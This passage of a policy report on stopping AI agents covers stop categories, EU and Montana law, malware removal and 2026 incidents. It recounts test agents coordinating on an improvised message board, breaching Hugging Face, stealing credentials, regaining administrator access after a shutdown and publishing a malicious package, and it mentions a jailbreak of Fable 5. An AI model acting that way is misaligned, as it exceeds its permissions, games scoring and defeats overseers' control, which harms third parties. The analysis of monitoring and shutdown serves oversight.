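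None of this undoes a completed trade. By the time Knight stopped sending orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion short, so it would have to buy shares to deliver to the purchasers. Cancelling its remaining orders would not have removed those positions. EU trading venues can revoke trades if certain of their systems malfunction, but that would not help a firm whose own software was at fault.

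The comparison with AI agents also has limits. An exchange keeps a record of each waiting order and accepts a standard message to cancel it. A purchasing agent may have left an order in a supplier's database, a promise in an email and a script on a rented server, and no standard message cancels all three. A trading firm knows which venues it is connected to, whereas an agent may have opened an account that nobody at the retailer knows about. Trading firms are also licensed and have compliance staff, unlike a bakery that uses an agent.

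The duty to identify the source of each order would transfer best. If every order, scheduled job and account carried the identifier of the agent that created it, the supplier could find and cancel the purchasing agent's repeat orders without cancelling those the retailer's staff had placed. A legislature could require these identifiers at least where agents create the orders, jobs or accounts through tools built for agents.

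### When an instant stop does harm

Cancelling orders quickly can disrupt the market, so ESMA recommends gradual procedures. An instant stop can be worse for an agent halfway through a task. Suppose an agent is paying 400 employees one at a time, and someone cuts the power to its server during the 173rd payment. The other 227 employees go unpaid. The bank may have received the 173rd payment, but the scaffold stopped before recording the bank's reply. If the agent resumes from its last record, it may pay that employee twice.

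Giving each payment a unique reference prevents duplicate payments if the bank rejects a second payment with the same reference. To pay the 227 employees who are still waiting for their wages, the company also needs another way to run the payroll.

Engineers have dealt with similar problems in factories. IEC 60204-1, an international safety standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop:

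- **Category 0** immediately removes power from the parts that move the machine.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop with the power on, then removes the power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

In these definitions, "power" means the power that moves the machine. A robot's computer can stay on while its arm has no power. An AI agent's nearest equivalent to the arm's power is its ability to act through tools, so the closest match to a category 0 stop is revoking its keys and cutting its connections. Halting the model is more like switching off the robot's computer, which may not stop the arm, because the arm may keep following its last instruction.

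Here is how the three kinds of stop might work for the payroll agent and for an agent that balances an electricity grid:

| Stop | Payroll agent | Grid-balancing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | The bank rejects the agent's key at once; staff must check what happened to the current payment | Batteries and power stations immediately stop receiving the agent's instructions |
| Category 1 | The scaffold starts no new payments, records the bank's reply to the current one, then loses its key | A separate controller moves equipment to preset levels while staff take over, then the agent loses access |
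| Category 2 | The scaffold finishes the current payment and waits, with its key still working | The agent stops changing equipment settings but stays connected |

A controlled stop is usually best for the payroll agent because it takes only a few seconds longer and leaves an accurate record. But if the agent is sending wages to a thief's account, staff should revoke its key at once and sort out the records later, because it is easier to help an employee whose wages are late than one whose wages have been stolen.

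An instant stop is more dangerous on the grid. Supply and demand have to stay closely matched at every moment, and a large mismatch can damage equipment or force operators to disconnect customers. Suppose the agent is drawing 200 megawatts from batteries during the evening peak. If the agent loses its connection and the batteries switch off when their instructions stop, the grid immediately loses 200 megawatts. If they keep discharging at the same rate, they may supply too much as demand falls later in the evening, or run flat. Power stations can absorb some of the change, but the operator needs to know in advance how much they can absorb.

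A safe state is therefore not always "off". The grid operator has to define a safe state for each piece of equipment. For example, the operator might set the batteries to reduce their output gradually over 15 minutes while gas-fired power stations increase theirs. The company using the payroll agent might define its safe state as having no payment in progress, a complete record of those already made, and no working key.

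A controlled stop leaves the system able to act for longer, so the stopping procedure should have a deadline and, like any other stop, should not depend on the agent's cooperation. If the payroll system has not finished within a minute, for instance, the bank should cut off the key anyway. On the grid, the deadline would have to give other equipment enough time to take over.

When staff only suspect a fault, leaving the agent connected after the stop lets it resume work quickly. But IEC 60204-1 doesn't allow a category 2 stop, which leaves the machine's power on, to serve as an emergency stop. A shutdown law should likewise require an emergency stop to disconnect the agent, because an agent that still has working keys may start acting again by mistake.

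### The EU's duty to allow a safe halt

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider must build in the means to do this, and the organisation using the system must assign competent people to oversee it.

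The Act doesn't define a safe state, so providers will have to work out what it means for each system. That is reasonable, because one definition would be unlikely to suit both a payroll program and a power station. But the wording refers to the system itself halting, so a provider could argue that its agent was in a safe state once the agent had stopped making payments, even if a script the agent had written was still running on another company's server.

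Another part of Article 14 comes closer to dealing with residual effects by requiring that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. If an AI system wrongly rejects a loan application, for example, a bank employee must be able to approve it. But the approval wouldn't necessarily undo the rejection's effects. If the applicant has already lost the house she wanted to buy, the bank can only compensate her.

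Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. The National Law Review notes that these include AI used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, is also covered. A grid-balancing agent would probably count as high-risk if its failure could endanger people or property. The kettle-buying agent almost certainly wouldn't, even though it could bankrupt the retailer.

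The Article 14 duty is also not yet in force, so it doesn't yet give anyone a legal right to demand a stop button. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. That law took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

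### Handing control to people or a backup

If a stopped agent was doing essential work, something else has to take over. The AI Kill Switch Act's graduated measures include moving such work to a backup, which doesn't help if the backup has the same fault as the agent.

People can take over slow work fairly easily. An employee at the retailer can order kettles by telephone, although she may need to know what the agent ordered that morning. Taking over on the grid is harder. If an agent adjusts thousands of batteries every minute, a few people in a control room can't do the same by hand. They might instead use a simpler automatic controller that keeps more power stations in reserve. This would cost more to run, but it might only be needed for a few days.

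A fallback also deteriorates if nobody uses it. Staff forget procedures, passwords expire, and new equipment may work only with the agent. The operator should therefore occasionally switch the agent off for a few hours, at a quiet time and with extra staff present. This can expose problems that a written plan won't show, such as the retirement of the only engineer who knew the manual procedure.

Montana nearly made such preparation a legal requirement. The original text of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), the Right to Compute Act, would have required deployers that let AI control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to consider the disruption a shutdown might cause and, every year, review and test a plan for continuing without the AI.

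The enacted section, the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), kept none of these duties. It requires only that the deployer develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. When developing the policy, the deployer must consider a recognised framework, such as the one published by NIST. NIST's framework recommends having a way to deactivate a faulty AI system, but the deployer does not have to follow this advice. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance.

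An amendment removed the shutdown requirement from this law, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports. The Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* records that the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025, but still describes it as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

The act might even make a later shutdown duty harder to impose. It requires government restrictions on the private use of computing to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure and return it to human control as an example of such an interest. The Montana Legislature replaced that example with the development of a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so Montana could still defend a shutdown duty in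 court, but it could not rely on the deleted example.

The deleted text would be a good starting point for another legislature. It put the duty on the company running the infrastructure, which is best placed to know whether its staff can manage without the AI. But the text would need a firmer deadline than "a reasonable amount of time", since a water company might have hours to take over while a grid operator has seconds.

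### Removing software from other people's computers

A fallback keeps essential services running, but it doesn't remove software the agent has left on other people's computers. The owners may not know the software is there, and the company responsible for the agent normally has no right to access their computers to delete it. US authorities faced a similar problem with PlugX, a malicious program that hackers had used to control computers and steal information from them. In January 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* that the authorities had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States.

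The operation relied on PlugX's built-in ability to delete itself on command. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia discovered the server the hackers used to control infected computers, and by July 2024 French police had taken control of it, Courthouse News reports. The FBI used the server to get the addresses of infected computers, then sent them the delete command, according to *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (Schneier, 2025).

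US courts issued nine warrants for the deletions, the first in August 2024. Before using the command, the FBI tested it to confirm that it worked, did not interfere with a computer's legitimate functions and did not collect file contents. It then arranged for internet providers to notify the owners. Other countries took part under their own laws. By late December, the authorities had sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses under a legal framework covering ten countries, according to The Hacker News (2024).

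The success rate is hard to calculate from these results. Schneier reports that at least 45,000 US internet addresses had communicated with the server since September 2023, about ten times the number of computers and networks cleaned. But one computer can use many addresses over time, so the difference doesn't mean that the FBI missed nine out of ten. SecurityWeek notes that the method could miss copies of PlugX on flash drives that were not plugged in at the time and on computers with no network connection.

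The safeguards used in the PlugX operation would also suit an operation to clean up after an AI agent: a judge's approval, a tested command that only removes the software, and notice to the owners. Investigators should also keep a copy of what they remove, because it may show what the agent was doing. The main technical difference is that PlugX had a known control server and a built-in way to delete itself, while an agent may write a different script for each computer and leave no way to contact any of them. In that case investigators would have to study each script and might have to ask each owner to remove it.

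The law on warrants may not cover such a case either. A federal rule lets American investigators use a single warrant to reach damaged computers in many parts of the country, but only when they are investigating particular computer crimes. Those crimes require someone to have intended either the unauthorised access or the damage. PlugX met that test because hackers had spread it on purpose. If an agent installed software on strangers' computers through a fault nobody intended, a judge might have no crime on which to base the warrant.

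Congress could close this gap by creating a civil order for removing software that an AI agent installed without permission. The agent's developer or deployer would have to hand over its records of affected computers and pay for testing the removal command. Investigators should first ask for the computer owner's consent if they can reach the owner in time. The order should cover deleting software but not restoring changed settings, because the owner may have adjusted other equipment to work with the new settings. In a hospital, for example, only the staff are likely to know whether changing a network setting back would disconnect a patient monitor.

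## How the agent incidents of 2026 were stopped

The companies that dealt with runaway AI agents in 2026 also had to clean up computers they didn't own. Four incidents show which kinds of stop those companies needed. The July breach of Hugging Face has by far the fullest public record.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how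 the test's scoring worked.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, copied credentials and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also used a customer's account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name, and took over a customer's application at the cloud company Modal. The harm to Hugging Face's customers seems to have been small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which seem to be connected with tests like ExploitGym.

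Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems without acting on the model behind the agents. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from noise, flagged the intrusion. The blogger Dubach reports that the agents entered its production systems on 11 July and that the company cut off their access on 13 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff closed the flaws, revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

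These measures protected Hugging Face, but OpenAI's agents were still running. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research network, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to learn that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's network led staff to the ExploitGym agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI announced that it was responsible on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown party, according to The Record's *OpenAI models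 behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI staff ended six groups of programs that agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the family of models involved was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. Two days later, it stopped all training and inference related to the model that had led the attack, including models derived from it. It then found another version from the same family still in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

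Stopping inference on that model family would not have been enough, because on 19 July agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access.

A stop limited to tools and credentials had already failed. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service that supplied them with software, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began rebuilding the service. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the early hours of 8 July agents were back on the internet. OpenAI had trained the main model during the weeks the message board existed, and thinks this training rewarded such improvised communication. Rebuilding a server therefore may not have removed everything the earlier agents left behind, because some of it may have been in the model's weights.

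Wijk and colleagues don't know why many of the attacking agents' runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face cut off access. Their remit excluded OpenAI's response, so the public account of who at OpenAI stopped what, and when, comes from the company itself.

### Anthropic's tests, a Medicare portal and the UK institute's tests

The Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases of its own, according to *Every credential was a read* (2026), a blog post from the security company Delinea. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 systems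 had run it.

Halting Mythos 5 in July would not have recalled the package. PyPI's operators could withdraw it to prevent new downloads. Anthropic could warn the owners of the 15 systems if it could identify them, but the owners would still have to delete their copies and check what the package had done. The disclosure came so long after the earliest tests that those runs may well have finished on their own.

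In June an OpenAI agent was active on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The activity came to light in August, and the Australian government learned of it in September. If the run was over by August, a stop order could only have prevented a repetition. A record of what the agent had read or changed would have been more useful to the government, because staff could have used it to reverse any changes and warn anyone affected. OpenAI would have part of that record in the agent's logs, and the portal's operator would have the rest. The dates don't show whether the agent changed anything. The AI Kill Switch Act's 15-day reporting deadline might not have helped Australia, because the report would go to the US government.

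The UK AI Security Institute gave agents live internet access in its tests, so the agents could affect outside systems without escaping containment. When an OpenAI model used another laboratory's exposed GitHub token, testers could have ended the run by stopping their own scaffold, but the token would have kept working until someone revoked it. The known facts don't show whether a tester stepped in or the run ended on its own.

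### Whether the testing exclusion covers the Hugging Face breach

The AI Kill Switch Act counts an event as a covered incident only if it happens outside structured testing. OpenAI would have a serious argument that the July breach happened during structured testing. It had set all the agents involved an ExploitGym task and had deliberately reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they were trying to pass. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

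The government could answer that the test had effectively ended. ExploitGym gave each agent a piece of software to attack, and Hugging Face was not one of the targets. By 11 July, hundreds of agents with different tasks were working together on a project that no tester had set. One reasoned that they had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Some had found the answer to their task days earlier and carried on only because they misunderstood the scoring. The bill's wording also gives the government some support, because courts often interpret a general phrase in the light of the specific term before it. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a court might read "other structured testing" as requiring one too.

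The government has the better argument about the attack itself, though a court might hesitate to impose penalties of up to $20 million a day under such unclear wording. It would have an easier case about earlier events, because agents first used the message board during training runs in May, and training a model is not obviously testing it. Later that month, an OpenAI team noticed both the board and forbidden internet access. If the secretary had known, the bill might have allowed an order about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

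The UK tests complicate the obvious fix of excluding only events whose effects stay inside a controlled environment, because an agent allowed to use the live internet affects outside computers whenever it loads a page. Congress could instead exclude ordinary use of public websites and a test's effects on systems whose owners have agreed to take part. The attack on Hugging Face would count under that rule, and so would using a stranger's token.

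The bill's loss-of-control item might not apply to Anthropic's case even without the exclusion. If the company's models were following their instructions, and hit real organisations only because staff had configured the tests wrongly, they may not have been pursuing an unintended goal.

| Incident | Would halting inference have ended it? | What would have remained | Who held the needed control | Would H.R. 9917 have been triggered? |
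|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, for new actions by the agents | Stolen credentials, programs on its servers, copied data | OpenAI for the agents; Hugging Face for its servers and credentials | Arguably yes, but OpenAI could invoke the testing exclusion |
| Anthropic's tests | Only while the runs continued | The published package and the copies on 15 systems | Anthropic, PyPI's operators and the systems' owners | Doubtful: these were tests, and the goal may have been the intended one |
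| Medicare portal | Only while the agent was active | Anything it had copied or changed | OpenAI for the agent; the portal's operator for access and records | Unclear: it depends on the agent's goal and whether it was in a test |
| UK institute's tests | Yes, for the run | The exposed token and anything done with it | The institute for the run; GitHub or the token's owner for the token | Probably not, because the test itself included internet access |

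### Detection, decision and execution

The time needed to stop an agent has three parts. Detection lasts from the start of the harmful activity until someone receives a warning, decision from the warning until someone orders a stop, and execution from the order until the stop is complete. A law about shutdown switches mainly affects execution, but most of the delay in July came before execution began.

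Eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the alert on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI about suspicious activity on its research network. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using an internal service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The failure was in that decision. OpenAI already had full control over the agents, so a duty to have a working off switch would have made no difference. When staff found more serious damage on 5 July, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know how significant the message board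 was, so they let the tests resume.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 GMT, and staff spent 5 hours and 34 minutes investigating and deciding what to do before they began stopping the runs at 17:37. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a server and created a new administrator account.

How long the shutdown took depends on what counts as finished. Staff deleted that administrator account about seven hours after they began stopping the runs. They had fully blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, but they didn't shut down the last known version from the model family until 29 July, almost ten days after they began. A legal deadline for shutdown would therefore need to specify whether it applies to one run, every run of a test, or every copy of a model. Credentials and accounts would need a separate deadline.

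### OpenAI's revised procedure

Since the breach, OpenAI has expected staff to pause an agent's activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that a monitor's alarm is false. This rule covers the most severe warnings, such as a breach of an important security barrier, for which OpenAI pages staff at any hour. It aims to page them within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity.

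The rule requires a justification for continuing a run, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody thought a stop was necessary. OpenAI is also clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve a restart, and is building tools to stop all runs of a particular test or type of agent at once.

Software can still do a lot in thirty minutes. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions from the whole attack, which lasted four and a half days. That averages fewer than three actions a minute, or about 80 in half an hour, but the records may be incomplete and the rate was higher in the busiest hours. If 700 agents each took one action a minute, they would take 21,000 actions before the deadline, more than Hugging Face recovered from the whole attack. Even a single action can do lasting damage. On 10 July one agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials to the message board,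 and after that any agent reading the board could use them.

OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test automatically if staff don't respond quickly to a page, and it eventually aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automatic shutdown makes sense for internal tests, because a false alarm wastes only some computing time and a few hours of a researcher's time. It would need more care with customers' agents, because one might be running a payroll or balancing a power grid when it is stopped.

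OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, because the agents discussed what they were doing quite openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the result doesn't show how well they would detect a new one. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had stopped the run in response.

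### When nobody knows whose agent it is

On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not which model they used. It thought the attacker might have tricked a company's hosted model into helping, or might be running a model with published weights. If the attack had still been under way and the US government had had the widest power in any of the bills, the secretary would have had nobody to send the order to. Ordering every developer to stop every agent would have disrupted thousands of businesses, and would have achieved nothing if the attacker was running a published model at home.

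Until someone identifies the agent, only the victim's own controls are certain to work. The two companies made the connection by comparing records. Both had found the same stolen credentials and outside account, and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. To speed up identification, a shutdown law could require each large developer to have a contact available at all hours and to check such details against its logs within a few hours of receiving them from a victim. If the agents belong to a foreign company, the victim's government may still need help from abroad. Schneier suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

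Before the agent's owner is known, stopping the wrong user can also hurt the victim. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on its own computers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to suspend users by pattern of use, and a victim's requests during an attack may look much like the attacker's. Developers should therefore let security teams verify their identity before an emergency.

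### Timed shutdown drills

A company can measure each part of its stopping time by staging an incident. The organisers run a harmless agent that imitates a dangerous one, for example by trying to contact a forbidden website that they control. Only a few people know about the drill in advance. Some drills should take place at night or over a weekend, when responses may be slowest.

The drill could record:

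- **Detection:** the time from the agent's first forbidden action until a person receives a warning, and how many staged actions nobody notices.
- **Decision:** the time from the warning until someone with authority orders a stop, including any time spent finding out who has that authority.
- **Computation:** the time until every copy stops answering test requests, and how many copies staff missed at first.
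- **Access:** the time until outside services reject the agent's credentials and its server can no longer reach them.
- **Residual effects:** the share of planted accounts, files and scheduled jobs that staff find and remove.
- **Identification:** the time the company takes to recognise its own agent from the details a victim could supply.

The results should include the slowest drill time as well as the average. If a company takes 10 minutes to stop its agents in nine drills but 15 hours in the tenth, its average is 99 minutes, even though no drill took close to that long.

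Organisers should also include false alarms, because otherwise staff could score well by stopping everything at once. That would be a bad habit in a company whose agents manage a hospital's appointments. Another drill could begin with a warning like the one on 27 June, when the evidence was real but looked like an ordinary side effect of the test.

A small business could run a simpler version. The kitchenware retailer might ask its supplier to call on a Saturday about an imaginary order for 3,000 kettles. The retailer would measure the time from when someone answered until the supplier's system rejected a trial order for one kettle placed with the agent's key. It would learn who is allowed to cancel the key, whether cancelling it works, and whether the weekend staff know that the agent exists.

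## Arguments for a wide, a narrow or no shutdown mandate

Drills can show how quickly a company stops an agent, but the law has to specify how much the company must be able to stop. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would stop and what would justify using it. Most of the public argument is about who would use it, and few people have said how much it should cover. This section therefore reconstructs arguments for wide and narrow mandates that their likely supporters have not spelled out. All sides can argue about a real case, the US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026.

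### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

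According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on Friday afternoon requiring a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees. Americans could in principle have kept their access, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

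On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to customers the next day. The settlement covered only these two models, so the government could send a similar letter about another model or to another company.

The two sides disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic says every model it tested, including some much less capable ones, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result, but anyone with Amazon's findings could repeat it, because several of the models are on sale to the public. Anthropic has since trained a filter that blocks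 the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) finds the order's legal basis plausible but uncertain. Export law covers technology as well as goods, and it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Model weights fit this description well, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model over the internet. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software, and in January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access. The government might be able to treat particular dangerous outputs as exports, but to justify banning all foreign use, it would also need to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

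Rozenshtein mainly criticises the procedure. He calls the order a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts" and thinks Congress should set standards and a defined process if the federal government is going to switch models on and off. Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

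The episode is good evidence about a government's power to withdraw access to a model and the damage a badly targeted order can do. It does not show how well a government could deal with stolen credentials or leftover scripts, because the order was not a response to a runaway agent.

### A wide mandate

A supporter of a wide mandate could argue as follows:

1. Agents do harm through actions, such as sending a payment or entering a hospital's network.
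2. Some harmful actions can continue, or begin, after the model has stopped.
3. Companies other than the model's developer often hold the controls needed to stop them.
4. A legal duty works only if it binds someone who can carry it out.

The duty should therefore cover an agent's actions, and bind developers, deployers and tool providers for whatever each controls. The Hugging Face breach and the malicious package that Mythos 5 published both support the premises that an agent's actions can continue and that other companies hold some of the controls.

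In IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian defends a similar approach to AI policy in general. He says policymakers should regulate AI's downstream harms sector by sector and look at all the organisations and safeguards involved. He was not discussing what a shutdown duty should cover, so he may not support a wide one.

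Senator Paul's question about doctors' prescription software is a serious challenge to this argument. A duty that follows actions could cover every business that lets software act. Anews reports that Paul also worried about search engines. Congress could limit the duty by the company's revenue, the setting where the agent works, or what the agent can do without a person's approval. The table below applies each limit to four examples. The revenue limit is the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of $500 million from the technology, and the setting limit covers health care and critical infrastructure.

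| Example | Revenue limit | Setting limit | Limit by what it can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small firm's program that warns doctors about drug interactions | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| A clinic's agent that sends repeat prescriptions to a pharmacy without approval | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| The retailer's agent that buys kettles | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| A small company's agent that controls batteries on the electricity grid | Exempt | Covered | Covered |

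The revenue limit addresses Paul's concern by exempting almost everyone. Nikki Bhargava, a technology lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, thinks the $500 million threshold should reassure ordinary businesses that only use AI. But the threshold also exempts the grid company, whose agent could cause a blackout. The setting limit covers that agent, but it treats an agent that shows a doctor a warning the same as one that issues a prescription no doctor has checked.

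Limiting the duty according to what an agent can do on its own is the best answer to Paul. Doctors wouldn't need to build anything into software that only advises them, because they can ignore the advice or close the program. A clinic whose agent sends prescriptions should be able to cut off the agent's access to the pharmacy and find the prescriptions it has already sent.

This limit requires the clinic to know what its software can do. Bhargava notes that large companies don't always know when a supplier has switched on AI functions in a product they already use. A program that only gave advice might start sending prescriptions after an update. The law should therefore require suppliers to tell customers before giving a product new powers to act, and to leave those powers off until the customer accepts them.

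Someone who prefers less regulation could reply that businesses can protect themselves by contract. According to TechTarget, some already ask their AI suppliers for a way to stop a system. That may work for the retailer and its supplier, but it does little for third parties such as Hugging Face, which had no chance to negotiate a shutdown clause for an OpenAI test it didn't know about.

### A narrow mandate

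The argument for a narrow mandate starts from the fact that only a few companies run the most capable models. Each can stop its own model, and an inspector can easily check that it has, whereas a duty that nobody can check may become mere paperwork. A supporter could conclude that Congress should require only these companies to be able to halt computation.

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) lends this reasoning some support. It argues that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Bhargava's expectation that few companies will reach the AI Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold also lends some support. In June, a single letter led one company to take two models offline worldwide within hours, without anyone instructing the thousands of businesses that used them.

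The same speed worries critics. If a developer doesn't know which account to suspend, it can stop one customer's agent only by halting the model, which also stops every other customer's work. Anthropic could have suspended any account in June, but the order defined its target by nationality. Asking every customer for a passport would make later orders more precise, but it would greatly reduce privacy. Governments would do better to define their targets by things companies already record, such as accounts and patterns of requests.

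A narrow stop also has little effect when a different model can do the same work. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026), Michael Aaron Cody argues that the June restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argue more broadly that blocking access to advanced models is not a sustainable answer to AI-enabled cyberattacks, as summarised in CSET's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026). Like the British government's objection to a domestic shutdown power, these arguments count more against relying on a shutdown as a lasting defence than against using one to end a particular attack.

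Residual effects are harder to deal with under a narrow mandate. Its supporters could leave them to existing law, since a retailer can cancel its own orders and police can seek a warrant to delete malicious software. But a retailer can't cancel an order it doesn't know about, and the rule on warrants may not cover damage that nobody intended.

The argument for a narrow mandate is a reason to bind only the few companies that run the most capable models, but not to limit their duty to computation. OpenAI had to delete accounts and storage areas its agents had been using in July, as well as stop the model, and nobody else could have done this. Inspectors can also check more than computation, such as whether a service still accepts an agent's key. Congress could reasonably exempt a business such as a bakery while requiring OpenAI to be able to stop everything its own agents do on its systems.

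### Restricting first and shutting down last

In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Representative Lieu wants the government to "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". Dangers differ in severity, and every restriction hurts some innocent users, so a government should choose a restriction that fits the danger. Lieu cites June as an example of what happens when officials have no measures between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

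Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a ladder of such measures, which a new AI security agency would apply:

- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer would fix the flaw and monitor the model.
- If a model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the agency could narrow access and require more detailed logs.
- If users could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, it could impose temporary restrictions until the developer fixed them.
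- An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

If Anthropic's account was right, the June jailbreak warranted a fix and monitoring. If Sacks was right, it warranted at least temporary restrictions. A ladder doesn't settle such a dispute, but it would have required officials to say how serious they thought the danger was.

Choosing the right measure takes time and technical knowledge. Rasser proposes a 72-hour review before an emergency order. He argues that three days would be enough, even though developers test their models for months, because the agency would only be checking a particular claim against what it had learned from testing the model before release. That seems realistic for a case like June's, where the main question was whether other models could do the same thing.

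But the agency would need enough staff. Rasser reports that the existing US body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has about 30 people and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped version would cost $84 million a year.

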